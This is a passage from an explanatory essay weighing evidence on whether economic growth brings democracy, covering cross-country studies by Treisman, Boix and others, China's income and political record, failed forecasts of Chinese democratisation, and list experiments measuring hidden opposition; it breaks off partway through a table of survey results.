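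Boix also found that income had a clear effect on democratisation between 1850 and 1920 and again from the late 1970s, but none before 1850, between the wars or at the height of the Cold War. He attributes the difference to the great powers. Before 1848 the Holy Alliance of European monarchies sent troops against liberal revolts. During the Cold War the Soviet Union blocked democracy among its allies, and the United States often preferred a friendly dictator to the risk of a revolution. Boix estimates that the effect was about 40 percent weaker in such a polarised world than when democracies dominated. Estimates that rely heavily on the 1990s may therefore overstate how much growth would promote democracy during renewed rivalry between democratic and authoritarian powers.

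Above an income of about $10,000 per person in 1996 dollars, further growth also stopped making a transition to democracy more likely. Boix points out that the few autocracies left at that level, such as the oil states, are hard to change.

Other economists objected to the statistics. As Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledged, fixed effects discard much of the variation in income, so errors in the income figures matter more. Democracy scales also have a ceiling, so a country that already has the top score cannot improve, however fast it grows. A sample with many such countries will make income appear to have no effect. Treisman reports that the estimated effect of income grew when researchers adjusted for the ceiling, and also when they used an estimator better suited to variables that change slowly. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that that estimator's assumptions do not hold here.

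### Ten to twenty years

Most of these studies looked at countries about five or ten years after their income changed. In *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, Treisman (2015) found that the effect of income takes longer, usually 10 to 20 years. He repeated the analysis in 2020 with data going back to 1820, fixed effects for countries and years, and five definitions of democracy. For countries that did not yet meet a given definition, he estimated how much a tenfold rise in income adds to the probability of meeting it in the next 5, 10 or 20 years.

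Treisman used base-10 logarithms, so his coefficients give the effect of a tenfold rise in income, which is more than most rulers will ever see. Multiplying them by log10 of 2, or 0.301, gives the effect of a doubling. For minimally competitive elections, the 20-year coefficient is 0.692, so doubling income adds about 21 percentage points to the probability (0.692 × 0.301 ≈ 0.21). For liberal democracy, the coefficient is 0.227, so doubling income adds about 7 points (0.227 × 0.301 ≈ 0.07). Income per head doubles in about 14 years if it grows by 5 percent a year.

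| Threshold | Tenfold rise, 5 years | Tenfold rise, 10 years | Tenfold rise, 20 years | Doubling, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally competitive elections | 0.103 | 0.369 | 0.692 | +21 points |
| Competitive elections, at least half of men can vote | 0.090 | 0.267 | 0.550 | +17 points |
| Competitive elections, all men can vote | 0.053 | 0.247 | 0.549 | +17 points |
| Polity score of 6 or more | 0.034 | 0.213 | 0.497 | +15 points |
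| Liberal democracy (V-Dem) | 0.070 | 0.129 | 0.227 | +7 points |

These estimates are rough. The standard error for minimally competitive elections is 0.204, so the effect of a doubling could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 33 points. For liberal democracy, the standard error is 0.126 and the plausible range is from just below zero to about 14 points.

The two results suggest that growth does more to bring contested elections than independent courts, a free press and limits on the executive. Treisman cites Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, who similarly found that income is more closely linked to electoral competition than to other parts of democracy, such as the quality of public deliberation. But the gap between 21 and 7 points may exaggerate the difference. The ranges overlap, and liberal democracy is a stricter standard that fewer countries reach in any 20 years, which leaves less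 for income to explain. The samples also differ, since the countries that could still become liberal democracies include some that already held free elections.

Neither figure measures liberalisation that stops short of competitive elections. Treisman's results therefore suggest that growth does little to turn autocracies into fully liberal states, but they don't show how often it leads them to loosen their controls a little.

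With democracy defined by the Polity score, Treisman estimates that doubling a democracy's income adds about 43 percentage points to its chance of still being a democracy 20 years later, roughly three times the effect on transitions to democracy. On these estimates, Przeworski and Limongi were right that income affects survival more than transitions, even if they were wrong that it has no effect on transitions. Acemoglu and colleagues dispute both effects, and report in a follow-up paper that they found no causal effect of income on transitions to or from democracy.

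### After the leader leaves

Treisman argues that income takes a decade or more to matter because development makes a country ready for democracy, but something else has to trigger the change. The trigger is unlikely in any one year but fairly likely over 20 years. He calls this conditional modernisation theory.

Researchers have proposed several triggers for democratisation. Ryan Kennedy found that economic crises bring down rich and poor autocracies alike, but that rich ones tend to become democracies and poor ones to get another dictator. Michael Miller pointed to coups and other violent changes of leader. Treisman found that any change of leader can be a trigger, even a peaceful handover or a natural death, and that crises and military defeats mattered only if they forced the ruler out.

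Treisman explains this by noting that reformers who take over an autocracy tend either to democratise it or to lose power quickly, so long-serving leaders are rarely reformers. Rulers also become less active after their first year. The danger to a rich autocracy is therefore greatest in a new leader's early years. A personal autocrat may avoid that danger for decades, while a ruling party that changes its leader regularly faces it at every handover.

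The theory also distinguishes growth from income. Fast growth makes citizens content and fills the treasury, so it helps the current ruler survive. High income, if it comes with education and industry, makes the country readier for democracy once that ruler has gone. Indonesia's income per head tripled under President Suharto, to more than $6,000, and as late as 1996 his rule looked secure. Two years later, after an economic crisis, protesters forced him out and the country became a democracy. The growth that had kept him in power had also changed the society his successors had to govern. This is close to Huntington's performance dilemma, except that success threatens the autocracy only after the ruler has gone.

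Treisman proposes three income zones. In the poorest countries only autocracy is stable, and in the richest only democracy is, unless oil money or an undemocratic culture keeps the autocrat in power. In the middle zone, either can last. People will not risk a protest unless they expect many others to join, so a regime may survive simply because everyone expects it to. A shock can change those expectations. Argentina was in the middle zone from 1912, when its income was almost $7,000 a head, until 1983, when it was nearly $13,000. It switched repeatedly between autocracy and democracy during that time and has been democratic since.

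A theory like this risks being impossible to disprove, because its defenders can say of any rich autocracy that its trigger has not yet come. The finding about leaders makes it testable, since it implies that transitions should cluster when many leaders lose power. This happened in the waves after the two world wars, when many dictators fell and the effect of income on democratisation rose. The late twentieth-century wave fits less well, because fewer leaders changed and poor countries such as Haiti and Pakistan democratised alongside richer ones such as Hungary and South Korea.

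Treisman also observes that the famous exceptions to modernisation theory did not last. Nazi Germany, fascist Italy and the Argentine junta all seemed too rich for dictatorship, and all became democracies. The immediate cause in each case, though, was defeat in war. By his count, about two thirds of democratisations followed mistakes by the rulers. A rich autocracy that avoided wars and managed its successions well might last longer than these exceptions did.

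### New evidence that the effect varies

An average effect near zero could also result from opposite effects in different countries. In *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, Cervellati, Jung and colleagues reran the analysis of Acemoglu and colleagues and found that higher income was associated with less democracy in former colonies and more democracy elsewhere.

Meyerheim (2018), in *Demography and Economic Development*, split the same data by when each country went through the demographic transition, the shift from large families to small ones in which parents invest more in each child's education. In the 34 countries that made the shift before 1960, γ was 0.137. In the 68 that made it later, γ was −0.089 and only weakly significant. His explanation is that growth in a farming society mostly enriches landowners, who already hold power, while growth based on skills enriches everyone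 else. When he used ten-year intervals, the signs were the same, but neither estimate was statistically significant.

Cervellati, Meyerheim and Sunde (2025), in *Income, Democracy, and Growth*, develop this into a broader theory. In their model of long-run growth and democratisation, the start of sustained growth, rather than the level of income, makes a transition more likely. Once people accumulate skills and other productive assets quickly, the interests of the elite and everyone else conflict less, so the elite has less reason to resist democracy. They tested the model by revisiting influential earlier studies, using differences in when countries escaped stagnation. They report that the model is consistent with the evidence and helps explain why earlier results were so mixed. If they are right, an autocracy would become more vulnerable once it started to grow steadily, even while it was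 still poor, rather than when it reached a particular income.

*Income and the (Eventual) Rise of Democracy* (Debowicz, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which economic growth reduces democracy at first and increases it later. Citizens divide their time between work and political activism. When they are poor, a higher wage makes them work more and protest less. When they are rich, more goods add little to their lives, so they spend more time seeking political rights.

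The researchers tested this on 151 countries from 1960 to 2010, with country fixed effects and Polity scores rescaled to run from 0 to 100. When they assumed that income had the same effect at every income level, they found no effect, as Acemoglu and colleagues had. They then allowed the effect to change at $40,000 a head in 2017 dollars. Below that level, each extra $1,000 lowered the democracy score by 0.83 points over the next five years, so a country that went from $10,000 to $20,000 would lose about 8 points. Above it, each extra $1,000 raised the score by 0.10 points.

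The turning point is the weakest part of the study. Debowicz and colleagues chose $40,000 after trying several values. At $35,000 neither effect is statistically significant, and fitting a smooth curve instead gives a turning point of about $150,000. With V-Dem's scores, the preferred method gives significant results at $50,000 and $70,000 but not at $40,000. The "poor" group is also very broad, since it includes Indonesia and Argentina when they democratised. Few autocracies without oil have reached the richer group, so the study provides little evidence about how growth would affect one that did.

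The negative effect of income on democracy below $40,000 is a stronger result, and it partly fits Treisman's finding that growth protects rulers in the short run. But Debowicz and colleagues still find a negative effect at ten-year intervals, and in one version at twenty, where Treisman finds a positive one. They measure income in dollars and democracy as a score, while he uses the logarithm of income and measures democracy by whether a country crosses a threshold. Nobody has yet shown which of these choices explains the disagreement.

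### What it is about development

Modernisation theorists attribute democratisation to changes that usually come with growth, rather than to high income itself. High income alone probably does not push autocracies towards democracy, since the Gulf oil states are rich but have not democratised.

One is the rise of new classes. Workers brought together in factories and cities can form unions and strike, while owners and professionals want political rights to protect their property. The evidence comes mostly from historical cases. Some historians see organised labour as decisive in early democratisation, while others think its role has been overstated, because strikers often wanted better pay rather than the vote. None of the cross-country estimates above isolates the effect of the middle class.

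Education has more statistical evidence behind it, but the results conflict. Schooling teaches people to organise, gives them confidence and creates readers for newspapers. Fabrice Murtin and Romain Wacziarg attribute half of the worldwide increase in democracy between 1870 and 2000 to the spread of primary education. Acemoglu and colleagues found no effect of education after 1960 once they controlled for fixed differences between countries. What schools teach probably matters too. Davide Cantoni and colleagues found that a school curriculum China introduced in the 2000s made students more sceptical of unconstrained democracy.

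Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel argue that economic development encourages democracy largely by changing people's values. In their account, early industrialisation replaces religious authority with bureaucratic authority, which is compatible with dictatorship. Later, when more people work with information and with each other, they come to value autonomy and free choice, and then demand a say in government. Inglehart and Welzel show that such changes in values came before changes of regime in many countries, which is better evidence than a simple correlation, although something else could have caused both. Debowicz and colleagues report that interest in politics and willingness to join lawful demonstrations first fall and then rise with national income, as their model predicts.

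Boix puts more weight on the mobility of capital. Landowners cannot move their land abroad, so they fear that poor voters will tax or seize it. Owners of financial assets can threaten to move them abroad, which keeps taxes down and makes democracy less frightening to the rich. A related argument is that a ruler who cannot easily seize people's wealth has to offer them political rights in return for taxes. Boix's regressions do not test this directly, because they measure income, not the kind of wealth people hold. Treisman doubts the assumption that democracy threatens the wealth of the rich. Autocracies have seized and redistributed land more often than democracies have, and democracy alone did not lead Western countries to tax the rich heavily. Many autocrats also fell to revolutions or to their own generals, without a wealthy elite deciding that democracy was safe.

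If growth threatens autocracies only through such changes, a ruler could try to pursue growth while suppressing the changes, for instance by controlling the news and preventing people from organising. Treisman thinks China and Russia are both trying to do this.

### How the premise fares on average

The evidence is consistent with autocracies lasting while they grow richer. No study finds that growth reliably brings democracy within a few years, and several suggest that it strengthens the ruler in the meantime. Even Treisman's estimates, among the most favourable to modernisation theory, imply that many autocracies could grow rich without democratising. If a typical autocracy had a 20 percent chance of introducing competitive elections within 20 years (an assumed figure), doubling its income would raise that chance to about 41 percent on these estimates, so it would still be more likely than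 not to remain without them.

Growth probably poses some danger to an autocracy. After a second doubling, the same autocracy's chance of introducing competitive elections would be about 62 percent, and most of the risk would come in the years after a change of leader. The evidence comes largely from before 1950 and from around 1990, so the effect may be weaker today. The evidence is also stronger for elections than for the wider freedoms of liberalisation, and nobody has measured well how growth affects partial liberalisation.

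Durable rich autocracies have been rare, though an average cannot show that they are impossible. In data up to 2016, Treisman found that only Singapore had passed about $25,000 a head without becoming a democracy or having enormous oil revenues. China was still under $15,000, a level at which autocracies remain common.

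## China as a counterexample

Critics of modernisation theory cite China more often than any other country. Whether China refutes the theory depends on how strong the theory's claim is.

Some people treat the link between income and democracy as a strict law, under which every autocracy democratises once its income passes a certain level. A single rich autocracy would refute that law, and the Gulf monarchies did so decades ago. Even if we exempt oil states, Singapore refutes it. China would add little unless we exempted city-states too.

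Lipset and most of his successors claimed only a tendency, which one country cannot refute. China can still be evidence against the theory, and the more likely a Chinese transition was under the theory, the stronger that evidence is.

A claim about timing is easier to test. Someone might predict that China will democratise within 20 years of reaching the income level at which South Korea did. If China stayed autocratic throughout those 20 years, the prediction would be false. The prediction has to specify both the income level and the number of years, because otherwise its defenders can always say that China needs more time.

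### Income since 1978

*Constant GDP per capita for China* (2025), a World Bank series on FRED, shows inflation-adjusted output per person rising from $386 in 1978, when Deng Xiaoping came to power and began market reforms, to $13,122 in 2024. This is a 34-fold increase in 46 years, with output per person doubling about every nine years.

China remained just below the World Bank's high-income threshold in the July 2026 update. Each July the Bank groups countries by gross national income per person in the previous year, converted to dollars at smoothed exchange rates. A country needed more than $14,375 to count as high-income in 2026, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). Human Progress gives China's figure as $14,230, 1 percent short. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) lists six countries that rose to a higher group, including Vietnam and the Philippines,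 but not China.

China has come this close before. Its income was only a third of the threshold in 2010 (Yicai Global, *When will China emerge from the middle income trap*), but by 2021 it was $144 short. The gap then grew to more than $1,200 in 2023 (South China Morning Post, *China has yet to join the ‘rich country’ club*) and shrank to $275 in 2024 (The Daily Star, *China on track to reach high-income status in one to two years*). Real output per person grew throughout, so China fell behind in 2023 because of prices, exchange rates and the threshold's yearly rise. The threshold has no political meaning, and its main practical use is in deciding which countries can borrow on easy terms.

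### Political openings and closings

China's politics changed while its economy grew. Under Mao Zedong, people could be persecuted for a remark against the regime to a family member, as Yang (2024) recalls in *China*, a survey of the country's political economy. *Shooting the Suns*, in The Ideas Letter, describes how people gained much more freedom in their private lives after 1978 because more of life took place outside the state. But the Party kept strict control of the media and universities and never tolerated independent organising.

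China's boldest political opening came early, when the country was still very poor. In October 1987 the Party's Central Committee approved the outline of a plan to reform the legislature, the legal system and the Party itself, and public debate became freer the next year. Deng was lukewarm, and Seminar's *Can China become a democracy* quotes his warning that "We cannot abandon our dictatorship". In the spring of 1989 students took advantage of the relaxed atmosphere to demonstrate in Tiananmen Square against corruption and for freedoms that the constitution already promised. The army crushed the protests in June.

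The legal system opened up next. *The Growth of Freedoms in China* (Rowen, 2001) lists a 1989 law that let citizens challenge officials' decisions in court and a 1994 law on compensation for illegal state actions. The number of lawyers grew from about 3,000 at the start of the reforms to 110,000 in 1997. Yet the ordinary courts had no jurisdiction over the Party, and a 1995 report put the conviction rate in criminal trials at 99.7 percent.

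Villagers also gained the right to choose their local leaders in competitive elections. Yang explains that these elections help the regime find capable village officials and hold them to account, because villagers know more about the officials than distant superiors do. The Party has never allowed open, competitive elections at county level or above.

Political controls were looser still in the 2000s. In *Tại sao Trung Quốc sẽ dân chủ hóa* (a Vietnamese translation of their article on why China will democratise), the political scientists Liu and Chen (2012) describe how people whose homes faced demolition began to invoke their property rights after a property law took effect in 2007. In 2011 an unusually large number of independent candidates ran for local councils, and a train crash near Wenzhou prompted heavy criticism of the government on the microblogging service Weibo.

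Xi Jinping became Party leader in 2012 and reversed much of this. *The Young and the Restless* (Gilley, 2019) reports that in 2013 the regime banned mention of seven subjects, including civil society, press freedom, judicial independence and the Party's past mistakes. In 2016 one scholar described the limit of two five-year terms for top leaders as "highly institutionalized". Two years later Xi had the limit on the presidency removed from the constitution. By some estimates cited in The Ideas Letter, a campaign that began in Xinjiang in 2016 put up to a tenth of the region's 11 million non-Han people in detention camps. The Party also extended its influence inside private companies, and from 2020 it imposed sudden restrictions on online finance, gaming, private tutoring and ride-hailing.

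The years from 2012 to 2024 are better evidence that growth alone does not bring liberalisation than the whole period since 1978. Output per person nearly doubled in those years, while the Party took back freedoms it had earlier allowed. The earlier decades are more ambiguous, because growth and partial liberalisation happened together. China's Polity score does not reflect either the loosening or the tightening. Yang notes that it has remained at −7.

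### Forecasts of a democratic China

Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor of public policy, was one of several scholars who predicted when China would democratise. In 1996 he predicted that Freedom House would rate China at least Partly Free by 2015. In 2001 he corrected his income projection and moved the date to 2020, admitting that it might seem to be slipping by a year every year. By 2007, according to a Stanford summary of his *When Will the Chinese People Be Free*, he had returned to 2015 for Partly Free and added that China would be Free by 2025.

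Rowen noted that in 1998 all 31 countries with an average income above $7,500, excluding exporters of oil and other raw materials, were at least Partly Free. He calculated that China would reach that level by 2020 if its output per person grew by 4.5 percent a year. Output per person grew by about 8 percent a year between 2000 and 2020, and China probably passed Rowen's threshold in the mid-2010s. His political forecast was still wrong, even though China grew faster than he had assumed. Rowen had conceded that no strong theory supported the link between income and freedom, but he thought the pattern across countries was strong enough to rely on. Such a pattern may not hold within a single country as it grows, which is why Acemoglu and colleagues compared each country with itself over time.

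Liu and Chen expected democratisation to begin around 2020, and they based this forecast on more than income. They argued that young people no longer compared their lives with the Cultural Revolution and took a secure life for granted. The government could pay for the welfare they expected only by printing money, cutting officials' perks or raising taxes, all of which had drawbacks. Graduates could not afford homes in the big cities, and private firms resented the state's favours to its own companies. Liu and Chen claimed only that important groups no longer firmly supported the regime, not that most Chinese people were seeking democracy. Many of these grievances were real, but people with grievances also need to be able to organise, and the Party became better at preventing that.

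Gilley predicted in 2004 that a transition would come around 2020 and no later than 2030. In 2019 he still thought China was ripe for one. He expected members of the elite to press for Xi's retirement as 2022 approached, but Xi took a third term as Party leader that year. The Diplomat's *5 ways China could become a democracy* (2013) put a high probability on regime change in China within 10 to 15 years, because one-party regimes had lasted 74 years in the Soviet Union, 73 in Taiwan and 71 in Mexico. The Chinese party has now ruled for 77 years.

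| Forecast | Made in | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowen | 1996 | Partly Free by 2015 | Wrong |
| Rowen | 2001 | Partly Free by 2020 | Wrong |
| Gilley | 2004 | Transition around 2020, by 2030 at the latest | First date missed, 2030 still open |
| Rowen | 2007 | Partly Free by 2015, Free by 2025 | Wrong on both |
| Liu and Chen | 2012 | Democratisation begins around 2020 | Wrong |
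| The Diplomat | 2013 | High probability of a change of regime by 2023–2028 | Still open |

These failures count heavily against the forecasters' methods but less against modernisation theory. Even Treisman's estimates would not have justified naming a year. Gilley himself acknowledged that, judging by the large cross-country datasets, the regime was far more likely to survive than to democratise. The political scientist Minxin Pei gave better advice in *How will China democratize*, a reply to Rowen. He thought it premature to name a date and more useful to ask how China could become free, and he warned against underestimating the Party's will and skill in holding on to power.

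### How the Party made growth compatible with control

Yang's account of that skill starts from two problems that every autocracy faces. The first is commitment. A ruler whom nobody can restrain cannot make believable promises, so a business owner who fears confiscation invests less, and an official who expects no reward works less hard. The second is information. A government learns what people want and where things are going wrong from elections, a free press and independent associations. A ruler who suppresses them learns less, and local officials have little reason to report bad news.

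Yang calls the older solution Autocracy 1.0. The ruler promises nothing, compels obedience through fear and accepts being poorly informed. In Mao's China, officials afraid of seeming disloyal sent false reports to the central government, which contributed to a famine that killed an estimated 30 million people between 1959 and 1961. Autocracy 2.0, which China developed between the 1980s and the early 2010s, still uses repression, but not as a first resort. It gives people their own reasons to want the regime to survive, and it lets enough information circulate for the central government to learn from it.

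For ordinary citizens, the main incentive is the chance of moving up. Entry to university depends on a single national exam, and children from poor families sometimes do very well in it. Permission to settle in a city brings higher pay and better public services. Yang argues that the state gains from keeping these opportunities scarce, because people competing for them have a stake in the system that awards them. Housing gives the middle class another stake. By 2015 nearly 90 percent of urban residents owned property, and in 2016 homes made up about two thirds of owners' wealth. Owners have reason to fear any upheaval that would lower the value of their homes. Yang admits that nobody has tested this directly in China, though research elsewhere has linked owning assets to political attitudes. Owners could also turn against the government if prices fell for long enough.

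In 2002 the Party, which had begun as a party of workers, formally opened itself to business elites, and many later joined the national legislature. They gained little power over policy, but they gained access to officials and some reassurance that the Party would not seize their firms. This gave them a reason to stay close to the state, whereas modernisation theorists had expected their class to demand limits on it.

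The prospect of promotion gave officials a reason to pursue growth. Suppose ten Party secretaries each run a prefecture in the same province. If the province promotes those whose economies grow fastest, each secretary will want local firms to flourish and will be less inclined to extort money from them. The centre can then leave the details to the secretaries and judge them by results. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou first found that faster growth made promotion more likely in a study of provincial leaders who served between 1979 and 1995, and Yang reports that other researchers have since found the same pattern at other levels of government.

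Researchers disagree about whether economic growth helped Chinese officials win promotion. The economist Yasheng Huang, in *Democratize or Die* (2013), cites an analysis by Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu, who found no evidence that officials with good economic records were more likely to rise. Yang accepts that factional ties also matter and that the contest was an informal norm. Growth may have helped officials only in some posts and periods. If patronage usually decided promotions, the Party's success would need another explanation.

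The Party tries to hear complaints without letting anyone compete for power. Yang explains that officials tolerate many small protests and critical posts because they reveal pollution, corruption and local anger before these problems spread. Officials stop protests that grow quickly or target the central government, and censor posts that could bring people onto the streets. Local leaders who fail to contain unrest can lose their chance of promotion, even if growth is strong. Intellectuals can influence policy through internal channels. According to The Ideas Letter, the daily work of Party cadres is to spot social forces that might become destabilising, then accommodate them, steer them into state-controlled bodies, or suppress them.

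Yang doubts this arrangement is stable. The anti-corruption campaign Xi began in 2012 has led to the arrest or stalled promotion of more than 4.7 million officials. Since then, loyally carrying out central policy has become a much better route to promotion, and local experiments bring less reward. The crackdowns on private industries also made investors doubt the Party's promises again. Yang thinks China may be returning to a more coercive system, with far better technology for running it. If so, China is largely moving away from the methods that made growth compatible with control, and its survival so far is weaker evidence that it can keep combining the two.

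### New money and old insiders

In Yang's account, bringing entrepreneurs into the Party solved a problem, but Kaire would expect it to create one too. In his theory, newly rich outsiders alarm regime insiders, and the leader represses opponents to reassure them. When economic reforms weakened Mexico's party elite, for example, presidents compensated the elite by repressing an opposition they had long tolerated. But the theory applies only when insiders are strong enough to threaten a coup, because otherwise the leader doesn't need to make such concessions.

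Kaire's theory fits China in 1989 better than China today. In the late 1980s, Party elders were strong enough to bring down two reform-minded general secretaries. Xi's rivals are much weaker, so the theory would predict less repression on their behalf, but Xi has tightened control. Fear of the elite therefore cannot be his main reason. He may want more control and have the means to get it.

Kaire's suggestion that the AI industry could give Xi an elite of his own may explain more. The state has promoted AI firms that serve Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent technology entrepreneurs. A founder whose contracts, data and licences all depend on Xi's allies has good reason to want Xi to stay. Growth would then produce a new elite, as modernisation theory predicts, but one that strengthens the leader. Yang adds that such firms have reason to feel secure, because the regime has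 little interest in expropriating companies whose products, such as facial recognition, help it stay in power.

Such support would not automatically pass to Xi's successor, because the elite would owe its position to Xi personally. Rich autocracies seem to be most vulnerable after a change of leader, so AI could make Xi more secure while raising the risk that the regime falls when he is replaced.

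### Is China too rich to be an autocracy?

China may not yet be unusual enough to count as evidence against modernisation theory. Treisman found that the only countries with incomes above about $25,000 a head were developed democracies, oil dictatorships and Singapore. He wrote that China, at its 2016 income, was no more anomalous than Uzbekistan or Iran.

The World Bank's figure of $14,230 cannot be compared with that line because it converts yuan at market exchange rates, while Treisman's figures are in 2011 dollars and adjusted for the lower cost of living in poorer countries. The closest recent figure is in Trading Economics' *China* (2026), which uses World Bank data to put China's income at $21,952 a head in 2023, in 2017 dollars and adjusted for the cost of living. American prices rose by roughly a tenth between 2011 and 2017, so this is about $20,000 in Treisman's units. Two more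 years of growth at about 5 percent a year would have brought it to about $22,000 in 2025. This estimate is rough because the two series measure income slightly differently and statisticians often revise their cost-of-living comparisons.

China is therefore still slightly below the $25,000 threshold. If it keeps growing by 4 or 5 percent a year, it will reach that level around 2028 and become the first large autocracy without great oil wealth to do so. The threshold is only the income above which there are no other such autocracies. One exception would not refute a tendency, but no one could still argue that China was too poor to be a fair test.

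Few countries have reached that level of income as autocracies. Taiwan and South Korea became democracies well before they were that rich. Rich autocracies may be rare because growth brings autocracies down before they become rich, or because few autocracies have sustained growth for long enough to get there. China has already done better on growth than most autocracies.

### Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore

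Optimists about Chinese democracy like best to compare China with Taiwan and South Korea, because both had authoritarian governments that delivered rapid growth. Liu and Chen put income per person in 1988, when both were democratising, at $12,221 in South Korea and $14,584 in Taiwan, in 2010 dollars adjusted for the cost of living. On the same basis, China had $7,544 in 2010. They argued that China could be judged fairly only once it reached those levels, which they expected between about 2017 and 2020.

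If we apply the World Bank's growth rates to Liu and Chen's 2010 figure for China, China passed South Korea's 1988 income in 2018 and Taiwan's in 2021. By 2024 it had also passed their figure for the Soviet Union in 1989. China has therefore spent about eight years above South Korea's level and five above Taiwan's, without any sign of a transition. This is enough to refute Liu and Chen's forecast, but not Treisman's finding that income takes 10 to 20 years to have its effect and usually needs a change of leader, which China has not had since 2012.

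In both South Korea and Taiwan, the rulers made the decisive concessions themselves. South Korea's military-backed government agreed to direct presidential elections in 1987, after mass protests. The political scientist Joseph Wong told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that Taiwan's ruling party, the Kuomintang, democratised, won elections, governed for about another decade and gave up power when it lost. He hoped that reformers in Beijing might see this as a model. A party that expects to win free elections has less to lose by holding them. But the Kuomintang's eventual defeat could equally discourage China's leaders from following its example.

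Sceptics reply that Taiwan and South Korea faced pressures that China lacks. Gilley, who disagrees, reports their view that both countries democratised only because of American pressure and their own social divisions. Both relied on the United States for their defence, and Washington has no comparable leverage over China, which does not. This makes the two countries a weaker guide to China than their incomes suggest.

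Singapore is the better precedent for a rich autocracy. In a passage that China Digital Times quotes, Rowen observed that in 2005 Singapore was the only country above $8,000 a head, apart from oil states, that was not rated Free. It was rated Partly Free. Singapore shows that an autocracy can become very rich without oil while the same party stays in power. But opposition parties can compete in its elections, on unfair terms, whereas China's Communist Party permits no rival. China would have to liberalise a good deal to become like Singapore, so Singapore is better evidence that a prosperous autocracy can last without democratising than that it can last without liberalising. Singapore is also a single city, which is far easier to govern than a country of 1.4 billion people.

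### How much one country should change our minds

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far China's record should lower our confidence in modernisation theory. The numbers here are illustrative and come from no study. Suppose that the theory is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, a country like China has a 0.5 probability of democratising within 20 years, and if it is false, the probability is 0.2. The 20 years pass and nothing happens. The theory gave that outcome a probability of 0.5, and its rival gave it 0.8, so the probability that the theory is true becomes

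(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.38

China's failure to democratise thus lowers the theory's probability from 50 to about 38 percent, or from 80 to about 71 percent for someone who was more confident beforehand. A version of the theory under which China had a 90 percent chance of democratising would fall from 50 to 11 percent, and one under which democratisation was certain would fall to zero.

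The answer also depends on when the 20 years began. If they began in 2018, when China reached the income South Korea had in 1988, only eight years have passed. If the chance of a transition is the same every year, eight years without one lower the probability only from 50 to about 45 percent.

Updating on China alone would also be a mistake, because people picked China as an example because it did not democratise. Taiwan and South Korea did, and on the same assumptions each transition was two and a half times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. Counting all three countries, with the full 20 years for China, raises the probability that the theory is true from 50 to about 80 percent. Adding Singapore as another case where the theory failed lowers it to about 71 percent. This calculation overstates the case for the theory, because Taiwan and South Korea were American allies in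 the same region and democratised at almost the same time, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

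## Genuine support and concealed opposition

The Chinese Communist Party has outlasted most forecasts of its fall, but its survival does not show that people in China accept its rule. To judge whether the Party has performance legitimacy, we need to know what people think in private.

### Why approval figures are hard to read

When pollsters ask directly, nearly everyone in China says they approve of the central government. The longest-running independent survey comes from Harvard's Ash Center, which designed the questions and had a Chinese polling firm ask them. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) reports eight rounds of face-to-face interviews with more than 31,000 people between 2003 and 2016. Over that period, satisfaction rose from 86.1 to 93.1 percent for the central government and from 43.6 to 70.2 percent for township governments, the lowest level.

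Some of this approval may be preference falsification, which means publicly expressing support that one does not privately feel. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term and used the idea to explain why the Soviet Union collapsed so quickly after looking so stable. People may falsify their preferences out of fear or out of a wish to seem respectable, a motive that also distorts polls in democracies.

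Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, asks readers to imagine a stranger knocking on their door, asking whether they trust the Communist Party and writing down the answer. Truex has never heard of anyone in China getting into trouble over a survey, but respondents can't be sure that they won't. Some also treat a survey as an exam with one correct answer, like the tests on Party ideology they took at school. Truex and Xiaoxiao Shen estimate that roughly 10 percent of citizens are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes toward the regime in surveys.

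Survey samples can also be unrepresentative. Large face-to-face surveys have become harder to arrange over the past decade, so researchers increasingly use online panels, which overrepresent young, urban and educated people. Truex has never seen a survey that adequately represented Tibetans or Uyghurs.

In the Ash Center's survey, more than half of respondents in 2003 told an interviewer that they were dissatisfied with their township government, which is evidence of some candour. But criticising a township official is much safer than criticising the country's leaders, so these answers are weak evidence that people were honest about the central government.

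### How a list experiment works

A list experiment is a survey method that estimates how many people hold a sensitive opinion without asking anyone to admit to it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". Respondents say how many they agree with, but not which ones.

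In an invented example, the first group agrees with 1.90 statements on average and the second with 2.55. The groups were chosen at random, so both should agree with the harmless statements equally often. The extra 0.65 must come from the added statement, so about 65 percent of people agree with it. If 90 percent say they support the government when asked directly, researchers usually take the 25-point gap as the amount of preference falsification.

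One of the method's weaknesses is noise, because people also differ in how many of the harmless statements they accept. With 1,000 people in each group and a typical standard deviation of 0.9 in their answers, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Asking all 2,000 people directly would reduce it to about 2 points.

Some respondents misunderstand the task or don't bother with it. People who pick a number at random average 1.5 on the list of three and 2 on the list of four, so their answers pull the estimate towards 50 percent. *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024) also discusses respondents who always pick the highest or lowest number. If they pick the highest, they answer 3 or 4 depending on their group, and the one-point difference makes it look as if they all supported the government. Respondents who always answer zero create no difference between the groups,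 as if they all opposed it.

A respondent's count also reveals their view of the government when none or all of the statements apply to them, as PONARS Eurasia's *Is Putin's Popularity Real* points out. Someone who agrees with nothing on the list reveals that he does not support the government if he truthfully answers zero. If he answers one to protect himself, the estimate of support comes out too high. Researchers try to prevent this by choosing harmless statements so that few people will agree with all of them or none of them.

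### What the lists show in China

The Chinese list experiments all find less support than direct questions do, but they disagree about how much less.

| Study | Sample | Opinion | Asked directly | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | National, face to face, 2012–13 | Trusts central government | 92% | 88% |
| Nicholson and Huang | 1,602 people online, 2018 | Trusts central government | 90% | 77% |
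| Nicholson and Huang | Same | Trusts local government | 72% | 67% |
| Carter, Carter and Schick | About 4,000 people online, 2020 | Supports Xi Jinping | About 95% | 65–70% |
| Carter, Carter and Schick | Same | Thinks China's system of government is best | 85–89% | Just over 50% |

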